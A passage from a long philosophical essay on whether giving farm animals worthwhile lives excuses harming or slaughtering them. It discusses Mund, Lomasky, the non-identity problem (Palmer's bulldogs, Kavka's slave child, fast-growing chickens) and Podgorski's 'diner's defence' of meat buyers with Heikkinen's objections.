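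Mund finds two differences between farmers and pet owners. Farmers may owe their animals more than owners owe their pets, because most owners did not bring their pets into existence. But farmers who breed for slaughter may owe less, because they never agree to look after an animal for much of its natural life, as pet owners usually do, at least implicitly.

Mund therefore compares farmers with a woman who breeds parakeets to sell. The market collapses, leaving her with many birds and no prospect of customers for years. Like farmers, she created animals that need care but did not plan to keep them for life. Mund is unsure whether she would have to take a better-paid job she liked less to support them. He is confident that she would have to give up luxuries such as a yearly holiday, streaming services, new rather than second-hand clothes, or a second car kept only for convenience. Her children's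 need for food, education or healthcare might outweigh the birds' needs, but their wish for luxuries would not.

The amended principle can still excuse slaughter if three conditions hold. The farmer must be unable to care for the animal, or able to do so only through tremendous sacrifice or by failing in extremely weighty duties. There must be nobody else available to take the animal, and it must be worse off alone than dead. But in such cases, the fact that the farmer bred the animal adds almost nothing to the justification. Mund points out that we could defend killing an animal to spare it suffering whether or not the person who kills it had bred it, and whether or not its life had been good until then.

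Mund's principle covers basic needs, but the farmer might meet all of our pig's basic needs and still give it less than +40. Parents don't wrong a child every time they fall short of the best childhood they could provide, and a farmer who gives a pig +38 when +40 was possible has hardly mistreated it. A better life was possible for the pig, but how much of the difference the farmer had to make up depends on what caused it. Untreated illness and constant fear are failures to meet basic needs, while the lack of a second wallow is not.

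### Practices that are good for both sides

Lomasky's principle, that a practice is acceptable if it benefits both humans and animals, is easier for farmers to satisfy, because it applies to the practice as a whole and doesn't require each act to be the best one for the animal. Mund assesses the principle on the assumption, shared by Lomasky but not McMahan, that a worthwhile life can leave an animal better off than if it had never existed.

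He also improves the principle by limiting it to acts necessary for the practice to continue, since the benefits of farming do not justify unnecessary cruelty. He excludes practices that violate rights, because the principle would otherwise permit McMahan's scheme of killing people at fifty. Lomasky accepts this exclusion and argues that animals have no rights. Mund grants, as Scruton argued, that humane farming depends on early slaughter. If the improved principle is true, it permits Frank to kill Connie.

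Mund then separates two considerations that make the principle attractive. The first is that killing Connie helps to keep the practice going, so that more hens will have good lives, farmers will have satisfying work and customers will enjoy their meals. These future benefits would count in favour of the killing even if the practice had not brought Connie into existence. The second is that Connie has already benefited from the practice that now requires her death. Only the second depends on how she came to exist, so Mund asks whether it can excuse the killing by itself.

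Mund tests this with two cases about cats. In the first, you foster cats that a shelter would otherwise painlessly kill. The shelter requires you to declaw each cat before its adoption, which harms it substantially, and will give you no more cats if you refuse. Saving those other cats may well justify the declawing. In the second case, the shelter has no such rule, and you declaw the cats out of unthinking habit. These cats have benefited just as much from your fostering, but that does nothing to show that you don't wrong them. Mund concludes that whether a past benefit cancels the wrong to the animal doesn't depend on whether the harmful act is necessary to the practice.

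His main counterexamples therefore involve killings that the practice could continue without. In one, dairy cows could live for twenty happy years but give milk for only five. Sanctuaries have plenty of room, and sending the cows there would cost the farmers nothing extra. The farmers could keep farming humanely and still give their families a middle-class life, but they slaughter the cows at five to make a little more money. In the other, people buy cats and dogs, give them happy lives, and have them painlessly killed when a long holiday or a house move makes the animals slightly inconvenient. They later buy replacements.

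All of these animals have good lives only because of the practice that kills them. Even so, the farmers and owners seem to wrong them, because they put a little money or convenience ahead of years of happy life. The dairy case is unrealistic, since no sanctuary system could take every retired dairy cow for free, but Mund needs only a case in which the animal has benefited and there is no strong reason to kill it. If the benefit were enough to excuse the killing, it would excuse it in that case too.

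A defender can make the weaker claim that the past benefit makes the killing less wrong, though still impermissible. Mund replies that anyone who benefits an animal by creating it also acquires special duties towards it, and that these duties add more to the wrongness of killing it than the benefit removes. He compares someone who kills a pet bred to order for them with someone who kills a similar animal that followed them home. The first killing seems worse to him, even though only the first animal benefited from being bred for its owner.

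This comparison is less convincing than his others. The person who ordered a pet also chose to become a pet owner, which Mund treats as a separate source of obligation, and that may be why the first killing seems worse. He also accepts that his reply does not apply to slaughterhouse workers, who did not create the animals they kill. So the weaker claim may hold for some people, but they would still need another reason for the killing.

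### "Nobody would have bred it otherwise"

Defenders can argue that the pig's only alternative to a life at +15 was no life at all, which is a better reply than any appeal to gratitude or ownership. Farmers breed pigs for money, and if looking after a pig properly wipes out the profit, a farmer who had to do so would not breed it. On this view, critics are wrong to compare the pig's actual life with one at +40, because that life was never available.

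Nozick said it would be worth pursuing the moral objections to a system that let parents do anything they insisted on as a condition of having a child, provided the child was still better off than if it had not been born, but he left the question open. Suppose a couple has a daughter only because they can make her work unpaid in their shop from the age of six. They really would not have had a child otherwise, and her life is worth living. When she turns six, they can still send her to school. Their earlier unwillingness to have a child on other terms explains why she might not have existed, but it doesn't prevent them from treating her properly now.

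The reply's phrase "never on offer" covers both a farmer who cannot give the pig a better life and one who can but refuses. Suppose a farmer makes a profit of £30 from a pig he keeps badly and £10 from one he keeps well, and will not breed a pig unless he expects to make at least £20. Although he would not have bred this pig if he had expected to keep it well, he can still keep it well at a profit and, like the landlord, prefers not to.

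If people's obligations depended on what they were willing to accept, greedier farmers would have fewer obligations. A neighbour with the same costs who was content with £10 would have to keep his pigs well, while the farmer who held out for £20 could keep his on bare concrete. It is hard to believe that a pig's claim to decent treatment depends on how much profit its owner demands. Farmers would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they needed. Nozick mentions that some people would object to the system only because of such administrative problems, but the case of the two neighbours is a problem even if everyone tells the truth.

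The case is different if keeping the pig well would lose the farmer £20. He may still be able to afford it, and if the money would otherwise have gone on a holiday, Mund's argument about the parakeet breeder suggests that he should pay at least for the pig's basic needs. If the loss would leave his children without food or medicine, he has a real excuse, but only for the harms he cannot afford to prevent. It does not excuse rough handling, or failing to make a cheap repair that would stop the pen from flooding. Whether he could have afforded to prevent a harm has to be checked for each harm separately, so it is not enough to say that farming is a business.

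Competition complicates the test. A farmer who spends more on his pigs may go bankrupt because supermarkets buy from cheaper rivals, so he can truthfully say that he cannot do better. But farmers, shops and legislators may be able to do together what he cannot do alone. If the law required every farm to meet the same standard, prices would rise, and the farmers who stayed in business might be able to afford better treatment. Fewer people would probably buy pork at the higher price, and farmers would breed fewer pigs, but that would not wrong the pigs they did not breed.

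A farmer can also foresee many of these problems. McMahan holds that one must either arrange the care an animal will need or not cause it to exist, so a farmer who knows he will not be able to pay a vet should not breed the pig. A defender of the larder argument can answer that not breeding the pig does it no good, and that its life would be worth living even without a vet. The argument keeps some force if +15 is the most that anyone could give this pig and the farmer does everything he can for it, because Mund's first principle may then excuse him for breeding it.

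Farmers can rarely say that an animal would not have existed without bare floors, crowding or untreated wounds, because they could change these conditions for the animals they already have. They can more easily say it about harms that come with an animal's body. A farmer can give a fast-growing chicken more room and drier litter, but cannot make it grow slowly by choosing a different breed, because a chicken of that breed would have been a different bird.

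## What if the animal could not have existed without the harm?

The larder argument is strongest for harms that come from an animal's genes, such as a fast-growing chicken's weak legs, because the animal's only alternative was never to live. This is an example of what philosophers call the non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong even though its apparent victims have lives worth living and would not have existed without it.

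### How a choice changes who is born

Each animal or person develops from one particular egg and sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a split-second delay would probably let a different sperm reach the egg. If your parents had waited a month, they would have had a different child, and you would never have existed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that the slightest difference in the conditions of conception can change who comes to exist.

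Public policies also change who is born, on a larger scale, because they affect who meets whom and when. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born "even if railways and motor cars had never been invented". David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* points out that people who run short of resources in the twenty-second century will owe their existence to couplings that would not have happened if we had turned down our thermostats and showered less often.

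The American philosopher David Boonin illustrates the problem with a woman called Wilma, whose story Gardner (2019), in *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, retells. A doctor tells Wilma that if she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she first takes a pill once a day for two months, her child will have normal sight. The pills are easy to take and have no side effects, but Wilma doesn't bother, and she has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a sighted son, Rocks. Pebbles has a life well worth living, and we can suppose that nobody else suffers from Wilma's choice. Most people still think she should have waited, but the following claims cannot all be true:

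1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Conceiving Pebbles makes nobody worse off, because her life is worth living and she could not have had any other.
3. Wilma acts wrongly.

Heikkinen sets out the same conflict using a climate policy, which is closer to Parfit's original example. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the policy changes who has children with whom, so the people who live in the poorer world would not have existed under conservation. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Parfit thought such a large fall in the quality of life must still give us some moral reason to conserve.

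### Bulldogs and chickens

The philosopher Clare Palmer applies the problem to animals in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (2012). She describes a female bulldog from a line of champions. The dog is very likely to develop bad hips and skin disease, may struggle to breathe, and overheats easily. She would probably need a Caesarean to have a litter, because bulldog puppies' heads can be too big for a natural birth. Studies suggest she will live between 4.6 and 6.7 years, at least several years less than an average mixed-breed dog. Her owners feed her, exercise her and take her promptly to the vet.

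The RSPCA, a British animal charity, calls the suffering of pets with extreme physical traits "avoidable harm". Breeders could avoid it by producing other dogs, but that would not have spared any particular bulldog, because a puppy with a longer nose and a smaller head would have been a different dog.

Palmer notices that breeders, unlike Wilma, want the trait that causes the harm. Wilma never wanted a blind child and would be delighted if Pebbles turned out to be able to see. Breeders choose bulldogs for the flat face that causes their breathing trouble. Similarly, poultry companies breed chickens for fast growth, which causes lameness.

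Suppose a fast-growing chicken in a well-run shed has a life of +5, and a slower-growing chicken in the same shed would have a life of +30. These numbers are also invented.

| What the farmer orders | Fast-growing bird | Slower-growing bird |
|---|---|---|
| A fast-growing chick | +5 | No life to score |
| A slower-growing chick | No life to score | +30 |
| No chick | No life to score | No life to score |

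Our pig lost 25 when the farmer kept it at +15 instead of +40, because the same pig could have had either score. The scores of +5 and +30 also differ by 25, but they belong to two different chickens, so neither chicken has lost 25.

The example assumes that the fast-growing bird has a life worth living. If its score were −5, the defence would fail whatever our view of non-identity, because even Boonin excuses creating a life only if it is at least as good as no life at all. The estimates of how much pain these birds suffer make a negative score a real possibility.

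The defence also covers fewer harms than it may seem to. *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (2018) explains that in the classic cases the misfortune is "baked into the state of the world" from the moment the person exists. Crowding and wet litter are not fixed in this way. Even a chicken's growth depends partly on how much it eats, so a farmer could spare it some lameness by feeding it less, though it would then be hungry. Palmer adds that a treatment given after conception might make a particular animal healthier. If such a treatment existed, withholding it would make that animal worse off. But breeders probably would not want a treatment that removed the trait they had bred for.

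### Animals designed to die young

McMahan imagines a kind of meat production that escapes his own objection to slaughter. Scientists create a breed of animal whose genes make it die, in good health, at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers keep the animals contented and collect the bodies. In ordinary humane farming, the farmer could breed an animal and then decide not to kill it, but here the act that creates the animal also determines when it dies. McMahan assumes that nobody has an antidote to the genetic change, so none of these animals could have lived longer.

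He tests the idea by changing his story about organ donors so that the extra people have genes that make them die at fifty with healthy organs. He doubts that anyone would find this attractive, but has trouble explaining what is wrong with it. It does not seem to violate a right to live past fifty, since a couple may have a child even if any child they could have would inherit such a defect. The scheme would create a class of people with shorter lives than their equals, but that inequality would not be bad for them, because they would otherwise not exist. The planners would not have to take organs without consent either, because they could create enough people to be fairly sure of finding volunteers.

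McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with the animal version, though he admits that the human version casts some doubt on this judgment. He also notes that if a gene like this occurred naturally in people, most of us would want to help parents avoid passing it on, whereas we might welcome it in a farm animal.

Palmer imagines a breeder who produces dogs that live happily for about two years, then develop an untreatable disease and die within a couple of weeks. The breeder sells them to parents whose children soon tire of pets, and who would refuse to take on a dog for ten years or more. These dogs have lives worth living and would not otherwise exist, but many people would find the business outrageous.

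Fast-growing chickens fare worse than McMahan's animals, because many of them go lame and somebody still has to kill them. Breeding McMahan's animals could therefore be acceptable even if breeding these chickens is wrong.

### Kavka's slave child

In Kavka's best-known case, as the philosopher Jean Kazez (2010) retells it in *The Ethics of Procreation*, a couple who want a yacht agree to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. They know they cannot get out of the contract once they sign it. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, adds that they have no way of freeing the boy, legal or illegal. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy's life is hard but worth living, and he does not wish he had never been born. Without the contract, the couple would not have conceived him.

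Kavka's case makes Salt's comparison with the slave-breeder exact. Salt's slave-breeder could free the child after its birth, so we can condemn him for keeping it in slavery without deciding whether he wronged it by creating it. Under their contract, Kavka's couple could not free their son, so they could only choose between having him as a slave and not having him. The slaveholder could still free the boy, and the boy's origin would not excuse a refusal. A company that breeds fast-growing chickens is in a position similar to the couple's with each bird.

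Nearly everyone thinks the couple did something terrible. To explain why, Kavka proposed extending Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so that it also forbids creating them merely as means. The couple break this rule because they want the boy only for the money he brings.

Kavka, like Kant, was concerned with rational beings. If we extended the rule to animals, it would forbid breeding chickens purely for their meat, even slower-growing chickens with excellent lives. That would end most livestock farming, but for reasons unrelated to the animals' suffering. The rule might also permit breeding bulldogs, since a breeder can love a dog for its own sake and still give it a body that overheats on a warm day.

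Kazez doubts that the wrong depends on using people. She imagines a couple visiting a state where every child becomes a slave at eighteen. They want a child, have no contraception with them and conceive there, although they could have waited until they got home and had a different, free child. They are not using anybody, but they still seem to have made a moral mistake. Rendall reports that Parfit raised a similar difficulty in 1982, pointing out that people who use up resources or bury nuclear waste are not using future people.

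Kavka gave two other explanations. One is that the boy's life falls below a minimum that everyone's life ought to reach. The other is that his parents exploit their power over whether he exists to "extort" unfair terms from him. Rendall thinks the second explanation can solve much of the non-identity problem. Someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an extortionate price exploits the buyers, even if the water saves their lives. In the same way, the couple exploit the boy by taking his freedom in return for his existence.

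We could accuse poultry companies of exploiting chickens by giving them life in exchange for their health, but this exchange is unfair only relative to some standard of what each side ought to receive. We are confident that every child is entitled to freedom, but much less sure what a chicken is entitled to. If we say that chickens are entitled to a healthy body, the accusation of exploitation depends on a prior claim about their rights.

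### Comparing the chicken with a healthier one

Many philosophers solve the problem by denying that a wrong act must make someone worse off. On an impersonal view, Wilma should have waited because Rocks's life would have gone better than Pebbles's. A farmer should likewise order the slower-growing bird because +30 is better than +5, even though the scores belong to different birds.

Palmer thinks this is the most promising explanation of what is wrong with breeding bulldogs. It also avoids an odd distinction between breeding animals to be ill and making healthy animals ill. She imagines a scientist who can either breed mice that will develop cancer or breed healthy mice and cause the same cancer with a drug. Both groups suffer equally. If only making individuals worse off matters, the scientist harms the mice that get the drug but not the ones bred to be ill. On the same view, a company would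 harm healthy chicks by laming them, but not chickens it bred to have equally weak legs. It is hard to believe that the method makes so large a moral difference.

The impersonal comparison works only if a healthier individual could have existed instead, and that isn't always so. In Palmer's example, the customers will take the short-lived dogs or none. Breeding the dogs then adds good lives to the world, and Palmer accepts that an impersonal view may even require it. Kavka's boy is a more serious problem for such a view. If the couple would otherwise have stayed childless, there is no happier child they should have had, and the boy's life adds to total welfare. A view that counts only totals therefore cannot explain why it was wrong to create him, although few moral judgements are more secure than this one.

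Comparing totals can also give the surprising result that a larger flock of worse-off birds is better. Suppose slower-growing chickens cost more, so people buy 800 of them instead of 1,000 fast-growing ones. At +30 each, the slower-growing birds total 24,000, far more than the fast-growing birds' 5,000 at +5 each. But if the fast-growing birds had lives of +25, their total would be 25,000, and the total view would favour the lamer, fast-growing flock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes narrower principles that require us to choose the better-off individual only when one would replace another. These avoid the result, but they give no guidance when the price of chicken changes how many birds farmers raise.

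### Harm that comes with a benefit

Another solution is that an act can harm an individual without making it worse off overall. In an example from the American philosopher Seana Shiffrin, somebody drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift to you, and it hits you on the head. You may be better off overall, because the gold benefits you far more than the injury hurts you. But Shiffrin holds that the gift has still harmed you, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

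Shiffrin distinguishes between harming people to protect them from something worse and harming them to give them something extra. A surgeon may open the chest of an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. It is much harder to justify injuring someone who is in no danger, without their consent, to make them rich. Breeding a chicken doesn't rescue it from anything, because a chicken that nobody breeds is in no danger. On her view, the pleasures of its life do not entitle anyone to impose lameness on it, so the larder argument fails.

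But the person under the gold bar had an uninjured head before it fell, whereas the chicken never had sound legs to damage. The view also counts against parents who have a healthy child, since they too impose harm in order to give a benefit. Every life contains pain, and no child consents to being born. Shiffrin accepts that this makes ordinary procreation morally problematic. A farmer who breeds the healthiest chickens available faces the same objection, since even those chickens will sometimes be ill or in pain.

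The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman defines harming someone as causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She compares an individual's condition with the normal healthy state of its species, even if that individual could never have reached that state. On her account, a chicken whose legs cannot carry its weight has been harmed.

Palmer objects that breeders can change what is normal. If her short-lived dogs became popular enough, it would be normal for a dog to live for two years, and on this definition breeding them would no longer count as harming them. This has arguably begun to happen with chickens. If most of them now grow too fast for their bones, weak legs are normal for a chicken. Harman could use the wild birds that chickens descend from as the standard, but she would need to explain why that is the right standard.

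Gardner asks whether the same individual would be better off if it existed without the condition, which avoids the appeal to species. Our fast-growing chicken would be better off with healthy legs, so its weak legs are a harm to it, even though nobody could have produced that bird with healthy legs.

In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) replies that this view makes every parent guilty of harm. On this view, Mort's parents harmed him by conceiving him because he would be better off if he lived forever, and Xavier's parents harmed him because he was born without X-ray vision. Boonin also asks why harm of this kind should count as a wrong, since Pebbles could complain only that her life is worse than one Wilma could not have given her. If causing a child's blindness in this sense were enough to make conception wrong, then Betty, who can have only blind children, would have to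 stay childless. Boonin finds that harder to believe than that Wilma did nothing wrong.

Even if breeding a lame chicken harms it, the good in its life might justify the harm. Kazez doubts that a slight surplus of good is enough. She imagines that whenever she skips her medicine, she is both wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children. One more minute of fun than of misery would not make skipping it permissible. This is persuasive, but her children already exist and would be better off if she took the medicine. The chicken has no better life available, so the example doesn't show that a surplus of +5 is too little to justify breeding it.

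### Rights that no life can satisfy

An act can also violate someone's rights while leaving them better off. The philosopher James Woodward describes an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent has saved Smith's life, but has still treated him unjustly.

Velleman argues that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and does not waive it by later being glad to be alive. If animals can have similar rights, perhaps a chicken has a right to a body that can carry its own weight. A farmer could not have given this same bird better legs, so the only way to avoid violating its right would be never to hatch it. Palmer doubts that it makes sense to have a right that nobody could fulfil. She also quotes Boonin, who asks whose right a breeder respects by not breeding an animal, since no animal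 then exists to hold the right.

Parfit suggested that people who are glad to exist might waive any such right. A chicken can't waive a right. Neither can an unconscious patient, but we assume that the patient would agree to a life-saving operation. Someone acting on the chicken's behalf might similarly accept bad legs as a condition of a life at +5.

The rights view explains why Kavka's couple acted wrongly, since everyone has a right not to be a slave. But Kazez points out that a good explanation should not also imply that enslaved Americans acted wrongly by having children before abolition, and the rights view seems to imply this because their children had the same right. A defender of the view can reply that the society that enslaved them committed the wrong, or that the parents' right to have children outweighed the children's right. A poultry company can't use either reply, because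 it designs the chicken's body itself and has no comparable right to breed lame birds.

The view is less useful when the inherited problem is milder or only shortens life. As Palmer observes, it is hard to see how parents violate a child's rights by having a child who will live well but die of a genetic disease at thirty. The strength of the objection to breeding fast-growing chickens therefore depends on how bad their condition is, and philosophers who set a minimum standard for a life disagree about what that standard should be.

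### Boonin accepts the conclusion

Boonin denies that Wilma acts wrongly. He thinks an act wrongs nobody if it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, and he finds that every attempt to show that Wilma does act wrongly leads to a less plausible conclusion. By the same reasoning, a farmer who orders a fast-growing chicken with a life of +5 does not wrong it by having it hatched, even if a much healthier bird was available.

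He explains our resistance as a natural mistake. People in a bad state are usually there because something has made them worse off, so we react the same way in the rare cases where nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have spent years thinking about this distinction still believe it is wrong to deplete the world's resources.

Boonin's conclusion is harder to accept the worse the child's life would be. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* considers a version in which Wilma's first possible child, Sandy, has a disease that leaves her life with only slightly more good than bad. Wilma could take the pill for two months and have a healthy son instead, but she finds this inconvenient and conceives Sandy. Boonin's approach permits this too, and it permits conceiving Kavka's slave child, though selling the boy may be wrong for other reasons.

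Heikkinen finds the implications of Boonin's conclusion unacceptable. He argues that if Boonin is right, we have much less reason than we think to limit climate change, protect democratic institutions for later generations, or secure a good start in life for our own children. Anyone who uses Boonin's conclusion to defend breeding lame chickens has to accept these implications as well.

### When the larder argument survives

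| Solution | A slower-growing bird was available | The only alternative was no bird |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal comparison | The argument fails, unless larger numbers make up for worse lives | It survives |
| Shiffrin | It fails | It fails |
| Harman | It fails, unless something justifies the harm | It fails, unless something justifies the harm |
| Rights | It fails if chickens have a right to a sound body | It fails if chickens have a right to a sound body |
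| Boonin | It survives | It survives |

Farmers can already buy slower-growing chicks, so they usually face the choice in the middle column. The argument's most reliable support in that case comes from Boonin, but accepting his view also means accepting that the couple did nothing wrong by conceiving a child for the slaveholder. Palmer thinks none of the other solutions is fully satisfactory either, but she concludes that we need a better theory, and that our lack of one does not make it acceptable to breed unhealthy animals. That seems right, because we can be more confident that the couple acted wrongly than that every wrong act makes somebody worse off.

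Producers may answer that shoppers won't pay for slower-growing birds, so in practice the alternative is no bird at all. But shoppers could choose a healthier bird, just as the parents in Palmer's example could choose a healthy dog. Shoppers' unwillingness to pay for a healthier bird does not show that one was impossible.

The larder argument is much stronger when every available breed has an inherited problem, the problem is fairly minor, and the animal's life is otherwise good. The breeder's position is then much like Betty's, and only views that also cast doubt on ordinary parenthood clearly condemn the choice. Even then, the argument excuses only the breeding, not how the farmer keeps the bird afterwards.

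## Does the argument excuse the people who buy the meat?

Someone who buys a chicken in a supermarket did not choose its breed, keep it in a shed or kill it. If the purchase affects any chickens, it affects ones that farmers have not yet hatched, and for them the alternative may be no life.

The philosopher Abelard Podgorski based a defence of meat eating on this point in 2020. His "diner's defence" excuses people who buy and eat meat but not farmers, and he allows that every possible way of farming animals might be wrong.

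### Podgorski's concessions

Lomasky answers the comparison with slavery by denying that animals have rights. Podgorski grants that animals have the same moral status as humans, with rights of the same kind and importance. He also grants that death is as bad for a pig as for a person, and that the benefit people get from eating meat is trivial compared with the harm farmers do to animals. He does not claim that breeding a second pig makes up for killing the first.

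He defends buying meat only from animals with lives worth living, and suspects that most existing farms don't give animals such lives. He thinks the life of an American hen in a cage with 67 square inches of floor, about two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper, is not remotely worth living. He thinks the case is strongest for beef, because typical American beef cattle spend about seven months, or half their lives, grazing.

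The defence also answers only one kind of objection, that buying meat contributes to harming animals. Buying meat might still be wrong because it harms the environment, rewards wrongdoers or makes the buyer complicit. Podgorski thinks such reasons are generally weaker. He says that enjoying a video of a cruel prank may be wrong, but it is not as bad as playing the prank.

### What a purchase changes

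Podgorski rejects two easier excuses. One is that the farmer does the harm and the shopper only pays for it, but that would also excuse someone who hired a murderer. The other is that a single purchase is too small to matter. But suppose farmers raise another 10,000 chickens each time sales grow by 10,000. Each purchase then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding 10,000 birds, so on average each chicken bought leads to one more being raised. The true figure is somewhat lower, because extra demand also raises prices. Podgorski cites Norwood and Lusk's estimate that eating another pound of meat increases production by about 0.7 pounds.

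Podgorski argues that buying meat affects animals almost entirely by leading farmers to breed new ones. Farmers plan their animals' lives closely, and most animals now alive will be dead before a change in sales alters what farmers do. He excludes hunting, where extra demand would shorten the lives of animals that exist anyway.

His argument then runs as follows.

1. An animal has no complaint about being harmed by an act that causes it to exist, if its life is good for it and the person acting could not have given it a better one.
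2. Buying meat causes new animals to exist, and the buyer cannot give those same animals better lives.
3. So if their lives are worth living, they have no such complaint against the buyer.

Heikkinen's weaker premise, that the animal's life is not worse for it than never existing, is enough for the first step.

The farmer gave our pig a life of +15 when he could have given it one of +40, so the pig has a complaint against him. The shopper whose purchase led him to breed the pig had only one alternative, which was to buy something else, and then the pig would never have existed.

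*Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* reaches a similar conclusion about Calvin, the customer whose order leads Frank to breed Connie the hen. Mund considers whether Calvin owes Connie care, as someone who orders a puppy from a breeder owes the puppy care. But Frank owns Connie, so Calvin probably cannot look after her, and if he fails her, he does so after the purchase. Mund also raises the possibility that Calvin wrongs Frank.

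### Theodore and the chocolate bar

If animals have the same status as people, the defence has to work for people too. Podgorski imagines a society in which parents love and care for their first two children, then have more only because they enjoy abusing them. They beat these extra children, but infrequently enough that the children are, on the whole, glad to be alive. They kill the children once the children are old enough to fight back. The parents of one such child, Theodore, plainly wrong him, because once he exists they could stop hitting him.

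Suppose you are about to buy a chocolate bar, and an infallible oracle tells you that buying it will set off a complicated chain of events leading to Theodore's birth. If you don't buy it, he will never exist. Podgorski thinks buying the bar is not wrong. He then changes the case so that Theodore will exist whatever you do, but buying the bar will cause his parents to abuse him more. In this second case, buying it is clearly wrong.

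In both versions, the chain of events is equally long and the parents do the hitting, so neither distance nor other people's choices can explain the difference. The versions differ in whether Theodore would have been better off if you had left the bar on the shelf. Podgorski concludes that buying pork is no worse than buying the chocolate in the first version, provided the pig has a life worth living.

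Heikkinen's reply appeared in October 2025. Nobody seems to have published an answer yet, but Podgorski anticipated some of the objections in the earlier article.

### Milk and the animals already alive

A dairy cow first gives birth at about two, and usually gives milk until she is between four and six. Heikkinen argues that farmers therefore have time to respond to demand for milk while she is alive, and that they are likely to do so by making her pregnant again. She would have existed without the further pregnancy, so she has grounds to complain about it. If she has the same moral status as a woman, forcibly impregnating her is a serious wrong, and so is paying somebody to do it. Heikkinen concludes that vegetarians who give up meat but go on eating cheese "have it backwards".

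Whether buying milk harms existing cows depends on how farmers meet the extra demand. If they already breed each cow as often as is profitable, they may raise more cows, which would owe their lives to the people who buy the milk. Or they may keep an old cow longer before sending her to slaughter, in which case buying milk could prolong her life. Heikkinen replies that when farmers send her to slaughter, people who buy beef may share the blame for killing an animal that doesn't owe its existence to them. That is a good objection to buying the beef, but it doesn't show that buying the milk harmed her.

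The same problem affects some meat. Breeding pigs live for about a year and a half to two years, which Heikkinen thinks is long enough for demand to make farmers breed more litters from sows already alive. If farmers raise additional sows instead, those sows need lives worth living too. Norwood gave negative scores to conventional breeding sows and the mothers of meat chickens. If he was right, such an animal has a complaint against the buyer whose purchase led a farmer to raise her, however pleasant her offspring's lives are.

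Podgorski might reply using a general theory of complaints that he published in 2021. According to Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, the theory has the following rules:

- If an individual exists either way, its complaint is as strong as its loss.
- If an individual never exists, it has no complaint.
- If an act creates an individual with a bad life, that individual has a complaint.
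- If an act creates an individual with a good life, its welfare helps to answer other individuals' complaints against the act.

If another pregnancy reduces a cow's welfare by 10 and produces a calf with a life of +15, the calf's life would fully make up for the harm to the cow. But many dairy calves fare much worse, especially those raised for veal. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the diner's defence, in which Podgorski avoids saying that a new animal's happiness can make up for harm to an existing one.

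Thornley finds a further problem with the theory. Suppose we can either create Amy with a wonderful life of 100, or create Amy with a life of 0 and Bobby with a life of 2. The theory forbids the second option, because Bobby's life of 2 does little to offset Amy's complaint of 100. Now suppose there is a third option, in which we create only Bobby, with a life of 1. The theory forbids an option only if some rival defeats both that option and everything that option defeats. The second option defeats the third, because Bobby is better off in it, but the first doesn't defeat the third, because nobody exists in both. So the theory now permits us to give Amy a life of 0 instead of 100, merely because we could also have created Bobby alone with a slightly worse life.

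### Buying a sausage roll and voting against slaughter

Farmers could spare animals that already exist, and other people could sometimes force them to. Heikkinen imagines someone who permissibly buys a sausage roll for breakfast and is obliged that afternoon to vote for a ban on slaughtering animals for meat. If we have strong duties to rescue people from being killed, and pigs have the same status as people, this person might even have to storm a slaughterhouse.

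This is odd, but it does not show that buying the sausage roll was wrong. The duty comes from the pigs' moral status and the farmers' treatment of them, so a vegan would have it too. Podgorski could accept the conclusion, since he expects people to remember modern treatment of farm animals as one of the darkest parts of our moral history. He worries that his argument could make people complacent about that treatment.

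The result matters more to anyone who hoped the defence would let them eat meat with a clear conscience and think no more about it. They could escape the duty by saying that a pig's death matters less than a person's, but then they would give up the concession that makes Podgorski's argument distinctive.

### Two steaks

Shoppers can usually choose between animals kept well and animals kept badly. Podgorski describes two steaks, one from cattle with lives barely worth living and the other from cattle with much better lives. Each purchase would lead farmers to breed different cattle, so neither herd would have been better off if the shopper had bought the other steak. This is the non-identity problem again, and Podgorski agrees with Boonin that either purchase is permissible.

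Heikkinen thinks we should not accept Boonin's conclusion, because it also weakens our reasons to limit climate change. He also rejects the reply that meat buyers can choose only between an animal existing and no animal existing, since they can buy meat from animals that were treated better or pay a sanctuary to raise animals.

Podgorski tries to distinguish buying steaks from cases like Wilma's. Wilma can conceive only one of her two possible children, whereas buying one steak does not prevent you from buying the other later. Heikkinen answers that money spent on the first steak is no longer available for the second, so shoppers are always choosing between baskets of goods. That is true, but Wilma could have had a sighted child with almost no sacrifice. A shopper who finds the two steaks side by side at the same price is in much the same position. If the better steak is twice the price,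 the shopper has a reason to buy the other one, and Wilma had no comparable reason for her choice.

Podgorski also suggests that the quality of the new life matters more when we intend to create someone. A woman who tries to conceive intends to create a child, while a diner intends to eat and at most foresees that a farmer will breed another animal. Heikkinen replies that governments do not choose climate policies in order to create people, yet it still seems wrong to leave future people much worse off. This reply is strong, because if a foreseen difference in the lives of future people can make a policy wrong, it is hard to see why a foreseen difference in the lives of future cattle should not matter at all, especially if cattle have equal status.

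In Podgorski's remaining example, each snack on a shelf comes with a file on the child who will be born if you buy it. He thinks it is wrong to buy a snack that leads to a miserable life, but acceptable to buy one that leads to a decent life, even when another snack would lead to a better life. Some people will disagree, especially if the two snacks taste and cost the same.

Someone who agrees with Heikkinen about the climate need not give up all meat for that reason. On one view he mentions, we need not create anyone, but if we do, we should create those who would have the best lives. This view allows a shopper to buy lentils, but one who buys beef would have to choose meat from the best-kept cattle, and might have to explain why the money should not support a sanctuary cow instead.

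### A chicken farm without a farmer

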